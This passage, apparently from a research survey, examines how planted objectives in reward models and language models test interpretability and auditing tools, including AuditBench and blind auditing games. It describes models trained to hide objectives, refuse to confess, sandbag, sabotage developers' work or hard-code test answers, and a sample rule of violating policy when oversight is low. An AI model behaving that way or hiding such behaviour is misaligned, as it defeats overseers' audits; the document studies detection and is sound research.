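Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimates are right on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption can easily fail. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for lists and nothing for length. If a rewriter uses lists in 60% of the responses it lengthens and 10% of those it shortens, RATE will estimate the effect of length as 0.25.

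The added sentence about mental health violates the same assumption. Adding this suggestion makes a short reply much longer, and removing it makes the reply short again, so a second rewrite can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of its length. A better comparison would add a neutral sentence of the same length.

Even so, for working reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE's corrected estimates. NCSOFT, a Korean company, had trained one of the models to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, length bias fell less than it first appeared to, partly because much of the earlier model's apparent bias came from the evaluation data.

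### Planting a preference inside a language reward model

None of these experiments trains a language reward model on altered labels and then examines its activations. Findeis and colleagues came close when they fine-tuned PairRM, a small preference model, on their planted labels as a baseline. The model matched all 30 labels in each dataset, but it had trained on those same pairs, so it may only have memorised them. They compared its accuracy but didn't investigate what it had learned.

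In such an experiment, researchers could use the methods above to measure R(A) for lists in the planted model and in its unplanted control, using the same rewritten responses. Subtracting the control's result from the planted model's would remove any preference for lists that both models already had. It would also remove the rewriter's side effects, if both models respond to them the same way. The difference would estimate the bonus that the planted model learned, which is a fair value for white-box tools to try to recover.

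A tool could draw only limited conclusions from that model. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies when it is mathematically possible to separate wanted factors from spurious ones in preference data. Separation is possible if researchers can observe a stand-in for the spurious factor, such as length, and that stand-in has enough influence on the data. Otherwise, the result requires several annotators who all care about every wanted factor. It also requires that no spurious factor influences all of them, because such a factor would be indistinguishable from a wanted one.

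If the list bonus affects every label, a tool might detect that the model rewards lists, but there is no way to tell from the data that this is a flaw. Planting the bonus in only some annotators' labels would make that distinction possible in principle.

Planting a known preference in a reward model would also help to explain disappointing results. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy made some early attempts to use sparse autoencoders to find undesirable features that raise the reward. They found this less fruitful than their black-box search, though they still consider it viable. With an ordinary reward model, it is hard to know whether the autoencoder failed to isolate the biases or the researchers failed to recognise them among its features. If they knew that the model had learned to give lists a higher score, they could look for features that respond to lists and test whether removing them lowers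 the score.

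## Exact rewards and rules trained into language models

Researchers can plant an exact objective in a policy even though it outputs no reward scores. Some train a language model on a reward they can calculate, and others train it on decisions that follow a written rule. They then check whether a tool can recover the objective's word scores, weights or conditions from the model's activations, explanations or behaviour.

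### A reward summed from a word list

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, trained three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). For a text s, the reward was

$$R(s) = \text{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{w \in s} V(w),\ -10,\ +10\Big)$$

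where V(w) is a word's average rating and "clip" keeps the total between −10 and 10. "Great" has a rating of 3.1, so "That movie was great" earns 0.62. If the text also contained "bad", rated −2.5, it would earn 0.12.

The researchers wanted to find "learned feedback patterns", which are changes that training causes in a model's activations and that help the model earn reward. They compared each trained model's weights with the original's and picked the five layers that had changed most, which were mostly the deepest. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from these layers, then, for each word, joined the five reconstructions into one vector h.

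A linear probe then had to predict the reward of a word from h. Training it on the VADER ratings would have given away the answer, so the researchers calculated different targets. They wrote sets of three texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and measured how far apart the vectors for the last words were:

$$y_{\text{great}} = \lVert h_{\text{great}} - h_{\text{okay}} \rVert \qquad y_{\text{awful}} = -\lVert h_{\text{awful}} - h_{\text{okay}} \rVert$$

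They rescaled these targets to the reward's range. Each target's size comes from the model, but its sign comes from VADER.

### What the probe recovered

Marks and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

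| Model | Tau | p-value | Pairs in the right order | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 55% | 82% | 91% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 52% | 81% | 92% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 51% | 76% | 84% |
| Probe with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 | 48% | – | – |

The fourth column can be calculated from the tau values if there are no ties. The best of these probes, with a tau of 0.093, would correctly pick which of two words the reward favours 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weak result despite its p-value, which shows only that a tau this large would be unusual if the true correlation were 0. For a given tau, the p-value shrinks as the sample grows, so with ten times as many words, a tau of 0.03 would have been about as significant.

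The signs look much better, but they are hard to reconcile with the tau values. If half the words were positive, the Pythia-160m signs alone would produce a tau above 0.35, even if the order within each group were random. The gap would make sense if more than 90% of the words had the same sign, but the paper doesn't explain it.

The paper lists the probe's predictions for eleven randomly sampled words, using GPT-Neo-125m. The probe correctly orders all 30 pairs of a positive and a negative word. Among pairs with the same sign, excluding ties, it gets 11 right and 10 wrong. For example, it scores "great" lower than "award", although VADER rates "great" higher. These results suggest that the probe can tell good words from bad ones, a distinction built into its training targets, but there is no evidence that it can rank words of the same sign by reward. Across all the negative words, the tau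 values ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, and none was significant at the 5% level.

Marks and colleagues suggest that the language models may not have learned such a fine-grained reward. They found that the probe was more accurate for words that the trained model produced more often. If they are right, the probe may have matched the learned reward more closely than it matched the planted one. But a model may also represent common words better for reasons unrelated to the reward.

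### Near-perfect probes without a control

The same method scored between 99.8% and 100% on two simpler tasks. The researchers trained four language models to prefer helpful and harmless responses, and separately trained the same four to prefer toxic ones. Another language model rewrote texts to be more or less harmful, and a probe classified each version as rewarded or penalised.

These figures don't show that the probes found a learned reward. Harmful and harmless texts use different words, and a language model represents those differences whatever reward it was trained on. The probes did equally well on both tasks, although the tasks rewarded opposite behaviour. A probe that only detected harmful text would do the same, because the researchers swapped the labels for the toxicity task.

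The researchers could have separated the two explanations by training the same probe on the original models, but the paper reports no such test. Its baseline is a probe with random weights, which shows that a probe needs training but not that the language model's reward training added anything. A side experiment with a different reward does compare a trained model with its original. GPT-4 described 50 autoencoder features from each, and 21 of the trained model's descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of the original's. That difference is suggestive, but the researchers warn that the descriptions partly reflect the film reviews they used to collect the activations.

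The best evidence that the method found relevant features comes from removing them. GPT-4 selected the features that seemed related to the VADER task, and the researchers set them to zero. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but stayed at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. The researchers don't report the effect of removing the same number of unrelated features, so some of the fall could come from general damage to the model.

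### Random preferences that common sense can't guess

A planted reward for positive words is easy to confuse with what a model already knows. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by planting random preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each make one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character has five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. The character picks the option with the higher total

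$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute i and $\omega_i$ is the weight. Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data contained 50 choices per character but never the weights.

The researchers first measured the learned weights by giving the trained models 5,000 new choices and fitting a logistic regression to the answers. These weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. They then tested the simplest black-box tool by asking the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute, without having them make a choice in the same conversation. The models' reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

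When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains almost none of the result.

A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences nobody had planted, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models report the weights by introspection. Training on the choices may simply have created a tendency to describe them correctly.

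### A decision tree worked through by hand

Asking a model about its rule works only if it answers honestly. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made honesty one of the experimental conditions. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree. Each input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numbers. A tree of depth d uses d of these fields, where d ranges from one to four.

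One of the three scenarios asks whether an AI system would violate a policy. The paper's example of a depth-3 rule answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A full tree also has to cover the other cases, and it might continue like this:

- **Low oversight, logging off:** yes if risk is above 70.
- **Low oversight, logging on:** yes if risk is 50 or below.
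- **High oversight, risk above 50:** yes if logging is on.
- **High oversight, risk 50 or below:** yes if logging is off.

For an input with low oversight, logging off and a risk of 90, the first line applies and the answer is yes. Raising oversight to high changes the answer to no, because the third line now applies and logging is off. Two other changes to the original input, turning logging on or lowering the risk to 60, would each also change the answer to no. The other seven fields, such as the user's trust score, have no effect.

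An investigator has to work out the decision tree from ten random inputs and the model's answers. The tree has eight leaves, and ten random inputs miss about two of them on average. There are 120 ways to choose three fields out of ten, so many wrong trees fit the examples.

Zhong and colleagues trained a third of the models to add a truthful reason to their answers ("yes, because oversight is low...") and a third to add a false reason, taken from a different tree that shares no fields with the real one. The rest learned only the answers. In the paper's example, the false reason is that the user is unauthorised, the request complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50. All three are true of the input, so a reader could not reject the explanation from that one case.

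The investigator is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples and one tool's output, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. Only the tool's output changes between conditions, so any gain over the investigator with no tool should come from that output. The researchers discarded any model that followed its tree less than 95% of the time. For the remaining models, they used only test inputs on which the model followed its tree.

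### Which tools helped

Two of the tools measure how sensitive the answer is to each field. The gradient tool takes the difference Δ between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" and calculates

$$s_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

for each piece of text t, where $e_t$ is the vector that represents it at the input. Adding these values over the words in a field gives the field's score. Relevance patching (RelP) is similar but changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the network. Circuit tracing, another of the tools, maps how features inside the network influence one another and the answer.

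| Added to the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, false | Field score, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4 |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2 |
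| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2 |

The 90% confidence intervals for accuracy extend about 2 percentage points either way. The field score (F1) combines the share of fields in the investigator's rule that are correct with the share of the true fields that the rule includes.

Truthful explanations helped more than any white-box tool. RelP raised accuracy by 4.7 points when there were no explanations and by 3.7 points when the explanations were false. The logit lens, sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

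RelP improved the field score by much more, 16.8 points. With depth-4 trees, 81% of the fields the investigator named using RelP were correct, but its rules included only 46% of the true fields. Accuracy on those trees was 61%, compared with 57% without a tool. Knowing the fields isn't enough, because a depth-4 tree has 15 decision points and RelP's scores don't show where the thresholds are. RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, its lead was about 10 points in both of those conditions.

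Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add. Let D be the examples, V the explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer. The best achievable accuracy with the tool exceeds the best without it by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond everything else. If a truthful explanation already gives the whole rule, I is 0 and no tool can help.

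This limit applies to an investigator who makes perfect use of the examples. A real investigator may not, so a tool can help just by drawing attention to something the examples already imply. The paper tests this with a program that samples 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and has them vote on each new input. With no access to the network, the program scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. The program has an unfair advantage because its design assumes, correctly, that the rule is a tree. Even so, some of RelP's accuracy gain may come from compensating for GPT-5.1's imperfect reasoning. The evidence that RelP extracts information from the network is stronger for the fields, where the program scored 68.0 and RelP 78.4.

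### What the tools were measuring

Because the trees are random, each field matters in some models and not in others, so the models that ignore a field serve as controls for it. In the models of car purchases, RelP gave the car's condition an average score of 9.0 when the rule used it and 2.5 when it didn't. One version of the autoencoder tool produced 123 mentions of condition when the rule used it and 110 when it didn't. It had detected that the text described the car's condition, which is true of every input.

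The researchers ran a broader version of this comparison on the five two-valued fields in 80 models. They calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which field was scored, and how much more depended on whether the rule used that field.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
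| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Autoencoder, ranked by distinctive features | 33% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The last row shows a different failure, in which the scores hardly depended on the field because the feature descriptions almost never mentioned anything to do with cars.

The autoencoders came from the original Gemma model, so they may have had no feature for a rule that training added later. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the training data to keep the network closer to the original, but it didn't help. They also had an AI coding agent try to improve the investigator for about 25 hours. After 78 versions, it had raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points over RelP and found no new source of information inside the network. But all the main results come from one small model and one narrow training recipe, and other researchers have since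 retrained Pando's models differently.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no access to the network's internals. It starts from the fact that training with a drift penalty has a known best policy. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_E$ the trained one and β the strength of the penalty, then

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

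where c(x) is a constant for each prompt. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 2% to 8% and leaves another at 2%. The first response must then have earned β log 4, or about 1.39β, more reward than the second. Without knowing β, an investigator can recover the reward only up to scale. The equation also assumes that training reached the best policy, which it may not have done.

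In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-70M on a coded reward and then tried to recover that reward from the model. The model completed sentences of the form "The (someone) is (adjective)". The reward was about 0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and about −0.5 for one on a toxic list, plus random noise of up to 0.2. Training reduced the number of adjectives from the toxic list from 151 out of 500 to zero.

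The researchers paired toxic outputs from the original model with non-toxic ones from the trained model, and fitted a linear reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher. Its tau with the coded reward was 0.40. If the coded reward included its noise, even a tool that separated the two lists perfectly would score only about 0.5, which would make 0.40 a better result than it appears.

However, the researchers had sorted the outputs by toxicity before giving them to the tool. Sorting the original model's outputs the same way might have produced much the same reward, without any information from the trained model.

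A larger test used a toxicity classifier as the planted reward for models with 70 and 410 million parameters. The recovered rewards classified human-labelled comments correctly 84% and 89% of the time, slightly better than the planted reward. This is ambiguous evidence of recovery, because a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes as the original.

Some runs accidentally provided a rough control because reward training barely changed how toxic the language model was. In those runs, the method failed to find a toxicity reward, and for the smaller model, the recovered reward was no better than chance. So whether the method reported a toxicity reward depended on the data.

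Joselowitz and colleagues also found that many different rewards fit equally well. They saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and eight of these rewards classified toxicity with about the same accuracy. Some gave toxic text large penalties, while others gave non-toxic text large bonuses. They see this as a strength because it offers a choice of interpretations, but someone trying to find the planted reward would have no reason to pick one over another.

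To reduce this ambiguity, *The Alignment Auditor* narrows its distribution over possible linear rewards in five rounds of data, then trains new policies on the average of the distribution. Policies trained after the first round avoided toxic words by repeating themselves, going off topic or stopping abruptly. From the second round on, the new policies reduced toxicity about as much as policies trained on the planted reward. With a planted reward for helpfulness, the recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher than the original's in about 73% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

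A narrow distribution isn't necessarily an accurate one. Using all the data in a single round gave similar accuracy but a much wider distribution. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's uncertainty and how unusual a text is, as evidence that the uncertainty shows when the method's answer is unreliable. For a linear reward, much of this correlation is automatic, because uncertainty about the weights has more effect when the features are further from average.

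The highest correlations come from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models and treated the reward model as the known answer. For each prompt, a new network received one response from the trained model and four from the original, and had to pick out the first. Its probability of choosing response i was

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

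The paper proves that this reveals the reward up to a constant for each prompt, with β absorbed into the scale. The recovered reward had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the five reward models and agreed with the known reward on 84–88% of pairs.

The paper doesn't report how well each recovered reward matches the other four reward models. All five score the quality or safety of responses, so they probably agree on many pairs. If the reward recovered from one model matched the others almost as closely, the method would have found only what good responses have in common, and nothing specific to the planted reward.

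Beigi and colleagues also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to those of the originally trained models 46–49% of the time, close to an even split. The researchers cite the small divergence between the two sets of policies, about 0.02 to 0.03. But in their comparison of methods, the untrained model's divergence from the trained one was only 0.046. Retraining on the recovered reward cut that to 0.024, closing about half the gap, although it recovered 94% of the gain in reward.

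Finally, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the recovered reward into features and looked for the ones behind reward hacking. They flagged a feature if its average contribution on hacked responses was more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that had learned to give overlong answers, this flagged 22 features, which covered repetition, unnecessary caveats, general wordiness and list-like padding. The method needs 100 to 500 examples of the hacking, so someone must already know what the flaw looks like.

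## Blind audits of language models with hidden objectives

In most of the experiments so far, the people running the interpretation tool knew what they had planted. Beigi and colleagues even needed examples of a flaw before they could look for the features behind it. Someone who knows that a model favours lists will notice one feature about lists among thousands, but a developer inspecting an ordinary model doesn't know what to look for. An auditing game tests whether investigators can manage without that knowledge. A red team plants an objective in a language model, and a blue team then investigates the model without knowing what it is.

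### The first game

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the format in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models by exploiting their supposed biases, and to keep this objective secret. The training documents described 52 fictional biases and attributed their discovery to a study at Oxford University. The biases included preferences for recipes that contain chocolate and for giving a country's population in brackets after its name.

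Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) says that teams spent tens of researcher-hours on the task, which it describes as uncovering the 52 biases. Uncovering the biases is different from finding the objective, because a team could list many of the biases without noticing what they have in common.

The game showed that people can find a hidden objective, but four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often they would. Three succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99% for the success rate. The same people also cannot play again to test another tool, because they now know the answer.

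### Rebuilding the model

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open language model. Their training had three stages:

1. **Documents.** The model learned about the 52 biases from the fictional documents.
2. **Preferences.** The researchers sampled six responses to each prompt, scored them, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest.
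3. **Concealment.** The researchers trained the model not to disclose its objective.

The score in the second stage is an exact planted reward:

$$R(x,y) = \text{number of biases that are both applicable and applied}$$

A language model decides which biases count toward the score. For example, a normal onion soup recipe earns 0 points, while one that includes chocolate and calls for "2.0 onions" earns 2, because the documents also describe a preference for unnecessary decimal places.

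### A general objective or a list of habits

A model could earn this reward by learning each habit separately, without any general aim of pleasing reward models. To check for this, the researchers removed every example where any of five chosen biases applied from the second stage. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of the five held-out biases and for five of the 46 biases used in training.

Preference training increased the model's use of both groups of biases. When the researchers instead trained the model only to imitate the high-scoring responses, it used the trained biases more but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. They suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias applied but the response ignored it, and that the model learned to ignore the bias by imitating them. Preference training avoids this problem because the model learns from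 the difference between two responses, and there is no difference to learn from when both ignore the held-out bias.

The model had read about the held-out biases in the first stage, so it may have learned only to do whatever the documents described. A harder test used new biases. The prompt included a news article that attributed a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that aims to please reward models should follow the preference more often when the article attributes it to them.

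In the rebuilt model, this difference increased only slightly during training, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original game's model, a version of Anthropic's Haiku, it grew by 11 percentage points. The evidence that the rebuilt model has a general objective is therefore weaker than the held-out biases suggest. An auditor who reported "a collection of odd habits from a fictional study" might be describing the model more accurately than one who gave the intended answer.

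### Finding the habits but not the objective

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on about 600 models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the same weights to models from other studies.

With the adapter, the rebuilt model's answers to 100 general questions disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, including one held-out bias, compared with 2 without it. But the answers never disclosed the objective of earning high scores from reward models. The adapter would score 31% under a rule that counts biases and 0% under a rule that requires the objective.

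Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a possible way to uncover the objective with a sparse autoencoder. They summed each feature's activation over the prompts from the second stage and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One feature was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding decimal places, recommending films or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases, which suggests that the model had linked these behaviours to one concept.

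However, the researchers knew which habits to look for. In the original Llama model, this feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. A blind auditor who read its usual description might have dismissed it. The researchers say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team.

### Replacing the auditors with agents

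AI agents can play the same game many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) gave an agent the model from the original game, along with chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early hypothesis and did not consider others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

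Much of that increase could come from extra attempts. If each agent has an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of four agents will succeed 43% of the time. The system that pools the findings still has to recognise the right one, but no individual agent has to investigate better.

The interpretability tools and the search engine were key to winning. Access to the training data is a large advantage in this game, since the documents describe the planted biases. The researchers also developed their agent on the same game they used to test it, so its success rate may be an overestimate.

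### AuditBench

One model with one objective can't show which tools work in general. AuditBench, the collection of 56 planted models introduced in the first section, covers 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another inserts hidden flaws when it writes reward functions.

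Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, of which 3,000 demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 fictional documents describing it. They then trained the models in each half not to confess to the behaviour, using a weaker method for some and a stronger method for others. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced those rates to about 2% and 1%.

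The investigator, an agent built on the small Anthropic model Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the target model and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also has one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submits up to ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour. Another language model compares these with the true description, and the run succeeds if at least one strongly implies the true description. Vague descriptions such as "the model is biased" don't count. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each target model.

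With ten guesses, some successes may be due to luck. This affects the success rates more than the comparisons between tools, because every configuration gets ten guesses.

### Which tools helped

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
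| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, prompts from the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box techniques. In text completion, the target continues a piece of plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator chooses the first words of the target's reply. These techniques helped a great deal when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the responses, but none of them helped when the agent had to write its own prompts.

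User sampling was especially useful for the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The target wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing users from different companies. With user sampling, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one, in the versions with weaker concealment training. It rarely did so with chat alone.

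The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. This table shows the average change in success rate from adding one of the five white-box tools to ordinary chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment training | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
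| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These averages include honesty steering, which did badly throughout. On the easiest models (first row), chat alone scored 40.2% and honesty steering scored 11 points lower, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Of those four, activation oracles and a different kind of steering were the strongest, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit overall.

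Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. On the version with document training and weaker concealment, the agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed towards AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling, when a second model wrote the prompts.

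This model is also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools. All 12 had the weaker concealment training, and six were among the 14 easiest models, the only group where white-box tools helped on average. Some of that benefit may therefore reflect the tuning. The researchers tuned the black-box tools in the same way, so tuning doesn't explain why those tools did better.

Even the best tool's success rate depended heavily on how the models were trained. Text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models and 82.6% on document-trained models with stronger concealment. Its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On the hardest group, trained on demonstrations with stronger concealment, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The next section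 considers how much of these differences comes from the planting method itself.

Shenoy and colleagues later tested their introspection adapter with the AuditBench agent and reported a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. These figures appear to predate a correction to the benchmark. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that some models with stronger concealment training kept writing after their replies ended and added a message from the user, because an average of 11.2% of pairs in the training data mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. Since text completion reaches 58.0% on the corrected models, the adapter's lead may be smaller than reported.

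### The gap between a tool and the agent using it

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately from the agent's investigations. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, but could not question the target. In another, a judge who knew the planted behaviour decided whether at least 10% of the outputs would point a blind auditor in the right direction. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to improve the agent's results.

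The judge's task is easier than the agent's because the judge knows the answer. A feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications" looks like strong evidence to someone who knows that the model cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The agents saw features like this one but asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for that kind of cheating.

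Agents never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model. They also wasted prefilling by choosing opening words that the target would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. The steering vector for honesty often made targets claim faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. Petri's reports had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with no tool, and half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation. The reports did help the agent find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

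This explains how a tool that provides true information can lower the success rate. The agent has a fixed budget, so time spent on the tool's output leaves less for questioning the model. A more capable agent might ignore the false leads and follow up the useful ones, which could change AuditBench's ranking of tools.

### Tool, investigator or search budget

An audit's success rate depends on the tool, the investigator and the amount of searching. AuditBench keeps the investigator the same, but not the amount of searching. Tool outputs don't count towards the agent's 25,000-token budget, and a single call to a tool that uses a second model can return 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each. An agent limited to chat has to write every question itself, and those questions count towards the budget.

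Text completion succeeded about 35% of the time when the agent wrote the prompts and 58% when a second model wrote them. The technique works the same way in both cases, so the additional 23 points come from better prompts and more of them. The lead of the three black-box tools over white-box ones therefore doesn't show that a model's outputs contain more information about its hidden behaviour than its activations do.

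A fairer comparison would give every configuration the same number of responses from the target. Researchers could also give some agents output that the tool produced for a different planted model. If those agents did as well as agents with the correct output, the tool would be helping by encouraging a more varied search rather than by revealing anything about the target.

The result of an audit also depends on who conducts it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to undermine Anthropic's work without hiding it. An automated agent tested the models and wrote a report on each, but its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. A human researcher who read the agent's highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

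The agent had collected the evidence it needed and had almost always flagged it in individual conversations. But it lost this evidence when it summarised about 2,100 conversations, because even the harmless models sometimes behaved badly. This resembles the gap in AuditBench, except that here the evidence came from ordinary questioning, and the person overcame the problem by reading more of that evidence.

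It also isn't clear how well success in these games predicts a tool's value in practice. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that a tool's benefit to an agent may not carry over from planted behaviours to ones that arise naturally. Developers already use some of these tools. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report that tools for turning activations into text are common in pre-release audits and were used in one during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

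Bazzani and Mossing created tests that have known answers but don't require a planted objective. In one, a language model answers a multiple-choice question incorrectly after seeing a misleading hint. The researchers remove the hint and check whether the answer changes, which shows whether the hint influenced it. A judge then has to determine whether the hint influenced the answer from the tool's description of the activations.

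Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, possibly because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. The tool kept getting better at the task it was trained on, describing activations precisely enough to reconstruct them. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

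### Games that include harmless models

AuditBench tells its agent that a planted behaviour exists, so the agent never has to conclude that a model is normal, which may be the correct answer in a real audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included this possibility in a game about models that deliberately underperform on tests. The red team trained two such models and three harmless ones. One harmless model shared several odd habits with an underperforming one, including double negatives, so the blue team couldn't treat odd habits as proof that a model was deliberately underperforming.

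*Diff Mining* reports that the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct answers on average, though the teams also had to say which tests were affected. Later, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter made the two underperforming models describe some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses. AuditBench models, which have other faults but not this one, did so in 15.8%. A single report of underperformance would therefore only about double the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming.

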